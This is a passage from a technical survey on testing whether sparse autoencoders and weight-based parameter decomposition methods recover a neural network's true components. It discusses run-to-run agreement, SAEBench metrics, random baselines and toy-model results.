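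Most failures were visible without running the rest of the network. The relative squared difference between what two latents add to the activations is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between their atoms, ρ is the cosine between their strengths across inputs, and r is the ratio of the overall sizes of those strengths. With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.8 and r = 1, this is 0.48, well above the limit of 0.25 that corresponds to half the size. Requiring a value of at most 0.25 wrongly predicted the outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Comparing atoms and codes together therefore captures most of what the ablation test measures, at a small fraction of the cost. Li didn't test language models.

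### Training for agreement

Some changes, such as the L1 penalty, raise agreement between runs but worsen reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little. This could reduce instability, but it substantially worsened reconstruction.

Choi and colleagues hypothesized that poor codes make the dictionaries from different runs diverge, so they replaced the encoder with a search. For each activation, their method (ConSDL) finds a sparse code with an L1 penalty, then recomputes the strengths of the chosen latents without the penalty before updating the dictionary. Another penalty keeps atoms that fire together from becoming too similar.

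On artificial data with 12,288 equally common components and about 60 active at a time, TopK atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.18 with the true components, little better than random. ConSDL recovered the components almost perfectly. The rule of thumb from Section 3 requires about 640 dimensions and 768 were available, so TopK failed even though the data contained enough information to recover the components.

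The gains were smaller on two vision and two language models. ConSDL's average matched cosine was 0.84, 1.9% above the best competing method, and the correlation between matched codes was 0.78, 13.3% above the best competitor. ConSDL takes more computation than an ordinary autoencoder, and Choi and colleagues haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

Runs can also be combined. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. Compared with an ordinary dictionary, it had far fewer unstable atoms and explained almost as much variance. But this selection would also keep any incorrect atom that every run learns, so high agreement in a pooled dictionary is weaker evidence of recovery than the same agreement between runs that weren't selected for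 it.

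## Test on real models, where the truth is unknown

Agreement between training runs can be checked without knowing the true components, but papers about real language models more often report indirect measures of quality, usually from a test suite called SAEBench. Each measure tests something that a dictionary of true components should do well, but a dictionary of wrong components may do it just as well.

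### What the indirect measures would show

| Measure | Procedure | What a high score would show if it tracked recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Compare the reconstructed activations with the originals | The dictionary contains the components behind most of the activity |
| Automated explanation | Have one language model describe a latent from texts that activate it, and another predict from the description where it fires | Each latent follows one concept |
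| Sparse probing | Find the few latents that best separate, say, French text from other text, and train a classifier on them | The concept has its own latent or small group of latents |
| RAVEL | Swap latent values between "Paris" and "Tokyo" so that the model puts Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French | Separate latents control separate attributes |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switch off the latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession, and check whether classifiers for other professions suffer too | Similar concepts have separate latents |
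| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier for profession on data where profession and gender coincide, switch off the latents most associated with gender, and measure how much of the bias disappears | A few latents hold the unwanted concept |

Explained variance is unreliable because a dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly with the wrong atoms. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out a different problem with explanation scores, which depend on how well the explaining model describes the latent as well as on the latent itself.

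The RAVEL score averages an edit's success at changing the target attribute and its success at leaving the other attributes unchanged. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so its RAVEL score is 0.5.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested the measures by preventing autoencoders from learning part of what they normally learn. They trained BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU autoencoders on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents per dimension, and compared them with three restricted versions:

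- In the frozen-decoder version, the atoms are random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen version, the atoms start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the directions that the encoder reads are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

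If ordinary training finds real components, the unrestricted autoencoders should win easily. Korznikov and colleagues report that the restricted versions nearly matched them, with 0.87 against 0.90 for automated explanation, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing (RAVEL). But no single restricted version achieved all three scores. These are the results for BatchTopK in layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active latents:

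| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which was much worse at editing, and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen decoder, which was worse at probing. With five latents instead of one, the fully trained autoencoder leads every restricted version by at least 0.05.

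Across all three layers, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the methods perform equally well, because each used only three seeds. In the table, the fully trained autoencoder leads the frozen decoder by 0.029 in single-latent probing, with a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.08 based on the reported spread.

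The editing results from the other two layers can't show that random atoms are as good as learned ones. All versions, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54 there, about the same as an edit that changes nothing.

### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

A cosine of 0.8 allows an atom to turn by up to 37 degrees. If s is its starting direction, the atom can become

0.8s + 0.6u

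where u is any unit vector perpendicular to s. In 2,304 dimensions, a random start is almost perpendicular to any given component, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore choose u to point along the component and raise the cosine from 0.02 to about 0.6. The closest of the 73,728 starting atoms could reach about 0.67. On SynthSAEBench, three of Korznikov and colleagues' four architectures averaged 0.5 or less without any such restriction.

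Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any soft-frozen atom can reach a given direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct for exact alignment, but it doesn't rule out atoms that point partly towards a component, which may be enough for a good score.

The editing scores suggest that the atoms' freedom to turn matters. Editing scored about 0.56 with frozen atoms and 0.728 when they could turn by up to 37 degrees. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to a cosine of 0.95, or 18 degrees, the score was still 0.681. The experiment can't show whether a small turn lets the atoms learn much of what editing requires or whether RAVEL doesn't require accurate atoms.

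The encoder also learns freely in both versions with a restricted decoder, and it is the only part that sparse probing and automated explanation use. In the audit described below, Chanin shuffled the atoms of a trained autoencoder so that each latent had another latent's atom, and neither score changed beyond noise.

The frozen encoder is a stricter control, and it did worse. It scored 0.638 in single-latent probing, and only about 30% of its latents had explanation scores above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. The fully trained autoencoder's explanation scores averaged 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the frozen encoder's above-chance probing score to the number of latents, since some random latents will match a concept by chance when there are tens of thousands to choose from.

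### What the random baselines imply

The baselines show that a good score on these measures doesn't establish recovery, but not that fully trained atoms are wrong. A measure that can't distinguish good atoms from bad provides no evidence either way. The February 2026 version of the paper went further and concluded that current autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". Korznikov and colleagues later limited the conclusion to the evaluation metrics, which is all this half of their evidence supports.

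There seems to be no published rebuttal. In their survey, Shi and colleagues accept the result as a warning that atoms which barely move from a random start can score well. Later studies with random controls give mixed results:

- *SAE-Audit* (2026) used latents to predict the outcomes of clinical trials. The best latent for each known attribute of a trial had an F1 about 0.18 higher than the best random direction, which scored 0.22. But predictions of whether a trial would be completed were only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than with random directions, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.9.
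- *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained dictionary with a random one of the same width and sparsity. The trained one scored 0.478 against 0.317 on a matching task with C++ code, but both scored 0.479 on C# code.

Learned latents can be better than random ones, but how much better depends on the task. An advantage would show only that training found something useful, which may not be the network's own components.

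Researchers can also randomise the network instead of the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues gave Pythia models of many sizes random weights and trained autoencoders on them. In many settings, the explanation and reconstruction scores were similar to those for trained models. A random network has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the input words, so a latent that fires on one word can be easy to describe. They therefore call for measures of how abstract a latent is.

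### Do the measures give the same answer twice?

Chanin's audit, published in May 2026, examined the measures themselves. It first evaluated the same published Gemma autoencoder five times with different random seeds, so any change in the score was noise from the measure.

The difference between two single scores has √2 times the standard deviation of one score. Because five repeats give only a rough estimate s of that standard deviation, Chanin uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives a smallest reliable difference of

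2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 tasks, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, original five datasets, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated explanation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, ten latents off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, ten latents off | 0.025 | 0.039 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. RAVEL's score, the average of two parts, has a standard deviation of 0.001, but each part has a standard deviation of almost 0.02. The errors nearly cancel in the average because repeats that change the target attribute more also disturb the other attributes more. A paper that reports only one part therefore gives a much less precise result.

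### Do the scores improve with training?

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b and scored them repeatedly during training. Explained variance, probing, explanation and RAVEL scores rose. TPP scores fell for all four autoencoders at settings that switch off 50 or more latents. SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders even at the standard setting of ten latents.

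Chanin treats a score that falls during training as a clear sign of a bad measure. This suspicion is reasonable, but it assumes that training improves the latents. The autoencoders in Section 5 started at the true dictionary and moved away from it because a wrong dictionary had a lower loss, so a good measure of recovery would have fallen. We can only tell whether the measure or the autoencoder is at fault if we know the true components.

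### Do the scores track known components?

For that test, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, using five architectures at seven sparsity levels, and built artificial versions of probing, TPP and SCR. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the true quality of the directions (MCC) and of the firing patterns (F1). A correlation of 1 means the measure ranks the autoencoders correctly.

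| Measure | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for single components, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing for combinations of components, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents off | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents off | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents off | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents off | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing does best, especially for combinations such as "component 17 and component 1,098 are both active". Probing for single components is too easy, since almost every autoencoder scored above 0.99 accuracy even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing also doesn't penalise latents that fire too often, because the classifier can set its own threshold, which helps explain why probing tracks firing patterns less well than directions.

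A measure that ignores the atoms can still track their quality because encoders and atoms tend to improve together in ordinary training. It fails when one changes without the other, as happened when the atoms were shuffled.

TPP at its standard setting is unrelated to the quality of the directions. Its correlation of 0.60 at the larger setting isn't reassuring, because the correlation was even higher, 0.71, when the test used rare components that the dictionaries were too narrow to include. TPP seems to measure something other than whether components have their own latents.

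At its standard setting, SCR ranked the perfect oracle, which has the true atoms and true codes, below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Without the oracle, SCR looks acceptable at that setting. The correlation also varied from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the firing rates or the variation in strengths. Each correlation comes from only five trained autoencoders, so much of the variation could be chance. The oracle's low rank and the reversal at larger settings are stronger reasons to distrust SCR.

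Both TPP and SCR nonetheless detected broken autoencoders, which is much easier than ranking working ones. On a real Gemma autoencoder, their scores fell to about zero when Chanin shuffled the atoms or randomised all the weights. With random weights, probing with five latents still scored 0.74 and automated explanation 0.69, compared with 0.86 and 0.79 for the original. A probing score of 0.74 can therefore look respectable to someone who hasn't tested random weights.

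Chanin advises against using TPP and SCR. Automated explanation and RAVEL need real language, so the artificial test couldn't include them, and their relation to recovery remains untested. The artificial probing tasks indirectly support the 113-task probing suite, which is also less noisy than the original five datasets.

### Can the best measure separate close variants?

Researchers usually compare autoencoders that differ in one setting. Chanin made this kind of comparison with four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested dictionaries they used at each training step, training each from three seeds. The choice of variant accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the 113-task score with one or five latents. The rest came from the training seed and fluctuations during training. With 16 latents, a different variant scored highest for each seed.

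Explained variance separated the variants more clearly and ranked them in the same order for every seed. The variant with one nested dictionary per step always had the highest explained variance, but the variant with two always did best in probing with five latents. A consistent ranking isn't enough to show which variant is better, because in the Section 7 test the architecture with the highest explained variance had the worst latents.

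### What a report on a real model should include

1. Include random baselines trained on the same data with the same settings. Korznikov and colleagues recommend all three restricted versions, and a network with random weights adds a check on the text itself. At least one baseline must randomise the part that the measure uses, so a probing result needs a frozen encoder.
2. Train each method and each baseline from at least three seeds, and report the spread. Choi and colleagues do this for their method and its competitors on the 113 probing tasks. Evaluating one autoencoder repeatedly isn't enough, because it leaves out the variation between training runs.
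3. State the smallest reliable difference. With three runs per method and a pooled standard deviation s, Chanin's formula gives 2.3s, and with five runs it gives 1.5s. (The paper prints 1.6s and 1.0s, which are too small.) If s is 0.005, two methods with three runs each must differ by more than about 0.011.
4. Claim only what the measure supports. A high probing score supports the claim that a few latents are enough to detect a concept, provided that the score clearly exceeds the frozen encoder's. A high RAVEL score supports the claim that edits to the latents can change one attribute without disturbing others in the layer tested. Neither supports the claim that the atoms are the directions the network uses.

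## Apply the criteria to components found in the weights

Parameter decomposition methods, introduced in Section 1, look for a network's mechanisms by splitting its weights instead of its activations. Most tests of these methods use toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers believe they know, and a few recent tests use small language models.

### What counts as a true piece

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for components found in the weights. The components must add up to the network's weights (faithfulness). The network should need as few of them as possible to produce its output on any one input (minimality). Each component should be as simple as possible, which here means having a low rank and involving few layers (simplicity).

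They start with the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which has the same form as the one in Section 8:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

With five inputs and two hidden units, W has two rows and five columns, and column c is the direction for input c. If only input c is active, the other columns hardly affect the output, because Wx multiplies them by zero, and the bias and the ReLU remove the interference they cause when Wᵀ rebuilds the input. Braun and colleagues therefore take the true mechanisms to be five matrices that add up to W, each with one column of W and zeros everywhere else. Each matrix has rank one, so it equals uvᵀ for some vectors u and v. It takes the dot product of its input with v and multiplies u by the result.

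Only the order of the components found in the weights is arbitrary. They can't be rescaled individually, as dictionary atoms can, because they would no longer add up to the weights.

### Why matrix factorisation finds too few pieces

Singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, splits a weight matrix W into at most rank(W) pieces. A matrix with two rows has rank at most 2, so SVD can't separate five mechanisms stored in it.

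The three directions at 120 degrees from Section 1 show the difference. As the columns of a matrix, they are

W = [1 −0.5 −0.5; 0 0.87 −0.87]

where the semicolon separates the rows. One SVD of this matrix has each row as a piece:

| Split | Number of pieces | Needed for input 1 | Needed for input 2 | Needed for input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD (by row) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| True mechanisms (by column) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

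Both splits add up to W exactly, so we can't use faithfulness to choose between them, just as we can't use zero reconstruction error to tell a true dictionary from a false one. The columns do better on minimality.

Non-negative matrix factorisation can use more pieces than the rank of the matrix, although Braun and colleagues say it cannot. It is unsuitable here because it requires non-negative entries, and W has negative ones.

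### Attribution-based decomposition

The method that Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), gives every component a full set of weights, as large as the original network. Training repeats these steps:

1. Add up all the components and penalise the squared difference from the original weights. This is the faithfulness loss.
2. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to each output.
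3. Add up only the components with the largest estimated contributions, run the network with those weights alone, and penalise the difference from the original output. This is the minimality loss. The researcher chooses how many components to keep.
4. Penalise the singular values of the components in use, each raised to a power below 1. This is the simplicity loss. With a power of 0.5, singular values of 1 and 1 cost 2, but 2 and 0 cost only 1.41, so the penalty favours low rank.

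APD needs a lot of memory because every component is as large as the network. It also works only within a narrow range of settings, and the right number of components to keep is unknown for a real network.

### Stochastic decomposition

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaces the large components with rank-one pieces, each confined to one weight matrix. A matrix can be split into more pieces than its rank. The method keeps the same faithfulness loss but doesn't need a separate simplicity loss, because every piece already has rank one.

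The main change is in how the method decides which pieces an input needs. For each piece, a small network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays fully on, one with 0.95 may lose up to 5% of its strength, and one with 0 may take any strength from none to full. One loss penalises any change in the network's output under these masks, both when all layers have masks and when only one layer does. Another penalises importance, so the small networks learn to give a high value only to pieces that the output depends on.

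The random masks help prevent a method from labeling pieces as unimportant just because their effects cancel. Suppose two pieces contribute +5 and −5 to an output. Removing both does not change the output, so a method that always removed all the unimportant pieces together could label both as unimportant. Random masks would often remove more of one than of the other, which would change the output.

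### Scores on toy networks

Both papers report the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) between the columns of W and the matching columns of the pieces. They also report a length ratio, which is 1 if the learned columns are as long as the true ones:

| Toy network | APD: MMCS | APD: length ratio | Stochastic: MMCS | Stochastic: length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden units | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
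| 40 inputs, 10 hidden units | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden units, extra identity matrix | Failed | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden units, extra identity matrix | Failed | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD found the right directions but made the columns 7–11% too short. It failed when Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix between compression and rebuilding, which adds a mechanism that the network needs on almost every input. In the smaller of these networks, the stochastic method correctly found five pieces for W and two for the identity matrix.

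The scores are weaker evidence for APD than for the stochastic method. They are computed one column at a time, so a single component equal to the whole of W would get a perfect MMCS and length ratio without separating anything. The stochastic method's rank-one pieces can't get perfect scores this way, because all the columns of a rank-one piece lie along the same line. Comparing whole matrices would reveal the problem, because W has a cosine of only 0.45 with each of five equally long single-column pieces. Plots of APD's components show that it did separate the columns.

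A harder toy network computes x + ReLU(x) for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so each neuron has to contribute to the computation for several inputs. In the weights leading into the neurons, APD and the stochastic method both found one piece for each input, although some of APD's pieces included part of a second input's computation. This mixing was more common when Braun and colleagues split the neurons between two layers. The stochastic method also worked on a three-layer version, which was difficult to decompose with APD, but its results on the multilayer networks varied with the random seed.

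APD split the weights leading out of the neurons into 100 pieces, roughly one per input. The stochastic method found 50 pieces that work together on every input, which amounts to a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that APD was wrong because it kept an unsuitable number of components. But they also say they were originally unsure which result to expect, so this part of the test had no independently known correct answer. The stochastic method also produced roughly one piece per input when the penalty on importance was too high, but the output error was then large, which is a reason to prefer the result with 50.

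### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) don't require the pieces to add up to the weights. For each input, they choose another input at random and measure the difference between the network's two outputs. The gradient of this difference shows which small changes to the weights would bring the outputs closer together or move them apart. They then learn a set of low-rank directions in weight space so that a few of them are enough to reconstruct each gradient.

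In their clearest test, Chrisman and colleagues trained a network with ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs to multiply its inputs by a matrix of random coefficients between 0 and 3. They chose the coefficients before training, so the true values are known. The method found ten directions, one for each input, and the coefficients they calculated from these directions matched the true ones with an r² of 0.92. The test confirms the coefficients only up to scale, however, because the method fixes the length of every direction and can't determine its sign.

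The method was less informative about rank. In another network, the 30 inputs came in six groups of five, and the inputs in each group were always positive or negative together, so each group should have a mechanism of rank 5. The method found the groups, but rank-1 directions reconstructed the gradients almost as well as rank-5 ones, so a low reconstruction error wasn't enough to identify the true rank.

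### Several mechanisms in one piece

A rank-one piece can contain more than one mechanism. Suppose one mechanism reads the first input, another reads the second, and both write to the same neuron:

[1 0; 0 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [1 1; 0 0]

The sum still has rank one. If the two inputs never occur together, the network needs one piece at a time whether the mechanisms are separate or merged, so the penalty on importance is the same. If the inputs sometimes occur together, the penalty is lower for the merged piece.

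*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical network with this problem on a larger scale. It fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of width 21 and uses only one circuit at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that read from or write to the same neurons, so the sum of each group also has rank one. The penalty on importance does not favor splitting the eight merged pieces into 64.

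Their remedy is an extra penalty on pieces that many inputs need. If a piece is fully important on n inputs in a batch and unimportant on the rest, the penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). Suppose two mechanisms are each needed on 100 inputs, and the extra penalty has half the weight of the ordinary one, as in their experiments:

| Inputs that need both | Cost of separate pieces | Cost of a merged piece |
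|---|---|---|
| 0 | 866 | 965 |
| 18 | 866 | 866 |
| 50 | 866 | 693 |

The extra penalty breaks the tie in favour of separate pieces when the mechanisms never occur together. But with these numbers, it can't prevent merging if more than about 18 of each mechanism's 100 inputs need both mechanisms. Correlated mechanisms can therefore still merge, much as correlated components do in a sparse autoencoder.

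The 2026 paper also reports signs of merging in practice. Some pieces seemed to take part in one computation when the activation pointed along their reading direction and in an unrelated one when it pointed the opposite way. The antipodal pairs in Section 8 are similarly ambiguous, with two components sharing one axis.

### One mechanism in several pieces

A mechanism with a rank above one needs several pieces, and there are many ways to choose them. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, for example, is the sum of

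[1 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 1]

but also of

[0.5 0.5; 0.5 0.5] and [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5]

If the network always uses the whole matrix, neither pair is more correct. Only the sum is meaningful, so the method needs a further step that groups the pieces. In the toy networks, the researchers already knew which pieces belonged together, so those tests don't show that the grouping would work when the correct groups are unknown.

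Bushnaq and colleagues added a grouping method in 2026. Its cost has two parts for each time the network needs a group: log₂ k for identifying it among k groups, and α times its rank for describing its weights. For two equally common rank-one pieces, where p is the share of one piece's uses on which the other is also needed, merging lowers the cost if

α < (p/(1 − p)) × (log₂ k)/2

With 10,000 groups, merging requires p to be above about 13% if α is 1, but above 60% if α is 10. The number of mechanisms therefore depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses, just as the number of features in a dictionary depends partly on its width. Bushnaq and colleagues say they didn't tune α carefully. Their method also considers only pieces needed at the same position in the text, so it can miss a mechanism that reads one word and acts on another.

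### Redundant mechanisms

Minimality can also hide a real mechanism. Suppose two mechanisms each add 10 to the score of the correct token, and 15 other tokens have a score of 0. The correct token's probability is 0.9993 with one mechanism and almost exactly 1 with both. Either one is enough, so marking the other as unimportant lowers the penalty on importance. Random masks don't prevent this, because the output is correct whatever happens to the spare mechanism.

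In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (July 2026), Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this on a toy transformer with two attention layers, built to copy a number from 1 to 15. During training they often switched off one layer or the other at random, which forced both to learn the task. The decomposition then missed many of the attention pieces.

They also devised a check that doesn't require knowing the mechanisms. If a piece has a hidden backup, removing that piece should do little damage to the full network but more to a reduced network containing only the important pieces. This check detected the backups in the toy transformer. In language models, it found no sign of missing backups for two memorised code completions, but some preliminary evidence of them for the web-styling language CSS. It works only when the backup compensates almost completely, so it applies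 to only a small fraction of pieces.

An incomplete list of components may be enough to explain how the network can produce an output, but it is not enough to erase a fact, because the network could still recall the fact through a backup that the list omits.

### From toy transformers to language models

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the stochastic method to a two-layer transformer that had to find an earlier marker in a sequence and repeat the token after it. To do this, the model first records, at the token after the marker, what came before it, and then looks up that token from the final marker. The decomposition found this circuit, with one piece in each of five attention matrices and 11 in the matrix that carries the token's identity. But they acknowledge that the ground truth is hard to establish even for a toy transformer, and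 most of their evidence comes from removing pieces.

Nobody knows the mechanisms of the 67-million-parameter language model in the 2026 paper. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all of its weight matrices, except those that convert tokens to activations and back, into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 are in use, and an average position in a text needs 205. With only the important pieces switched on, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The pieces therefore reproduce much, but far from all, of the model's behaviour.

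Making eight times as many pieces available hardly changed how many the method used. With a different cut-off for counting a piece as used, the number stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In comparable transcoders, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to width. This suggests that the weights limit how finely the method can divide them, which is an advantage over dictionaries such as transcoders. However, the pieces could still be the wrong ones even if their number is stable.

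A stricter test is to search for the most damaging way to switch off supposedly unimportant pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues included such a search in training, and then ran longer searches on the finished decomposition:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Removing certain combinations of "unimportant" pieces therefore destroys the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. If 100 unused circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output at random, their total is typically about 0.1, but removing only the negative ones raises it to about 0.5. This is a fair objection to a search that can tailor its choices to one input. But the search in the table, which chose the values of r to do the most damage, had to use the same values for all 128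 sequences in a batch, a restriction meant to stop it from exploiting such noise. The collapse therefore probably also reflects real flaws in the decomposition.

Agreement between training runs was also low, with an average best cosine of 0.28 between whole pieces from different runs, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. Mechanisms of higher rank can be split into pieces arbitrarily, which could explain some of the disagreement. But grouping the pieces raised the average only to 0.32, so either this explanation is insufficient or the grouping is poor. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions instead of one true set of mechanisms.

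Vigouroux and Sharkey tried to decompose only what a model uses for chosen inputs, leaving everything else in one large remainder. On the same language model, they targeted the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different seeds produced similar pieces, especially in what the pieces read. Decomposing both prompts together gave 77 pieces, 69 of which closely matched pieces found by decomposing each prompt separately. However, the model uses 1,708 pieces of the full decomposition on the same two prompts. Pieces that always act together on such a narrow target can merge, so consistent results on two prompts don't show that the 77 pieces are separate mechanisms in general.

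The most convincing evidence comes from an edit that the method wasn't trained to make possible. In a larger, 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two pairs of pieces, each with one piece specific to "numpy" and one to "pandas". They swapped the directions in which the pieces write and adjusted their strengths. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. They tried only these two pairs, and a short memorised phrase is easy to edit. But the edit would probably fail if the pieces merely reproduced the right output, because the prediction depends on what each piece reads and writes.
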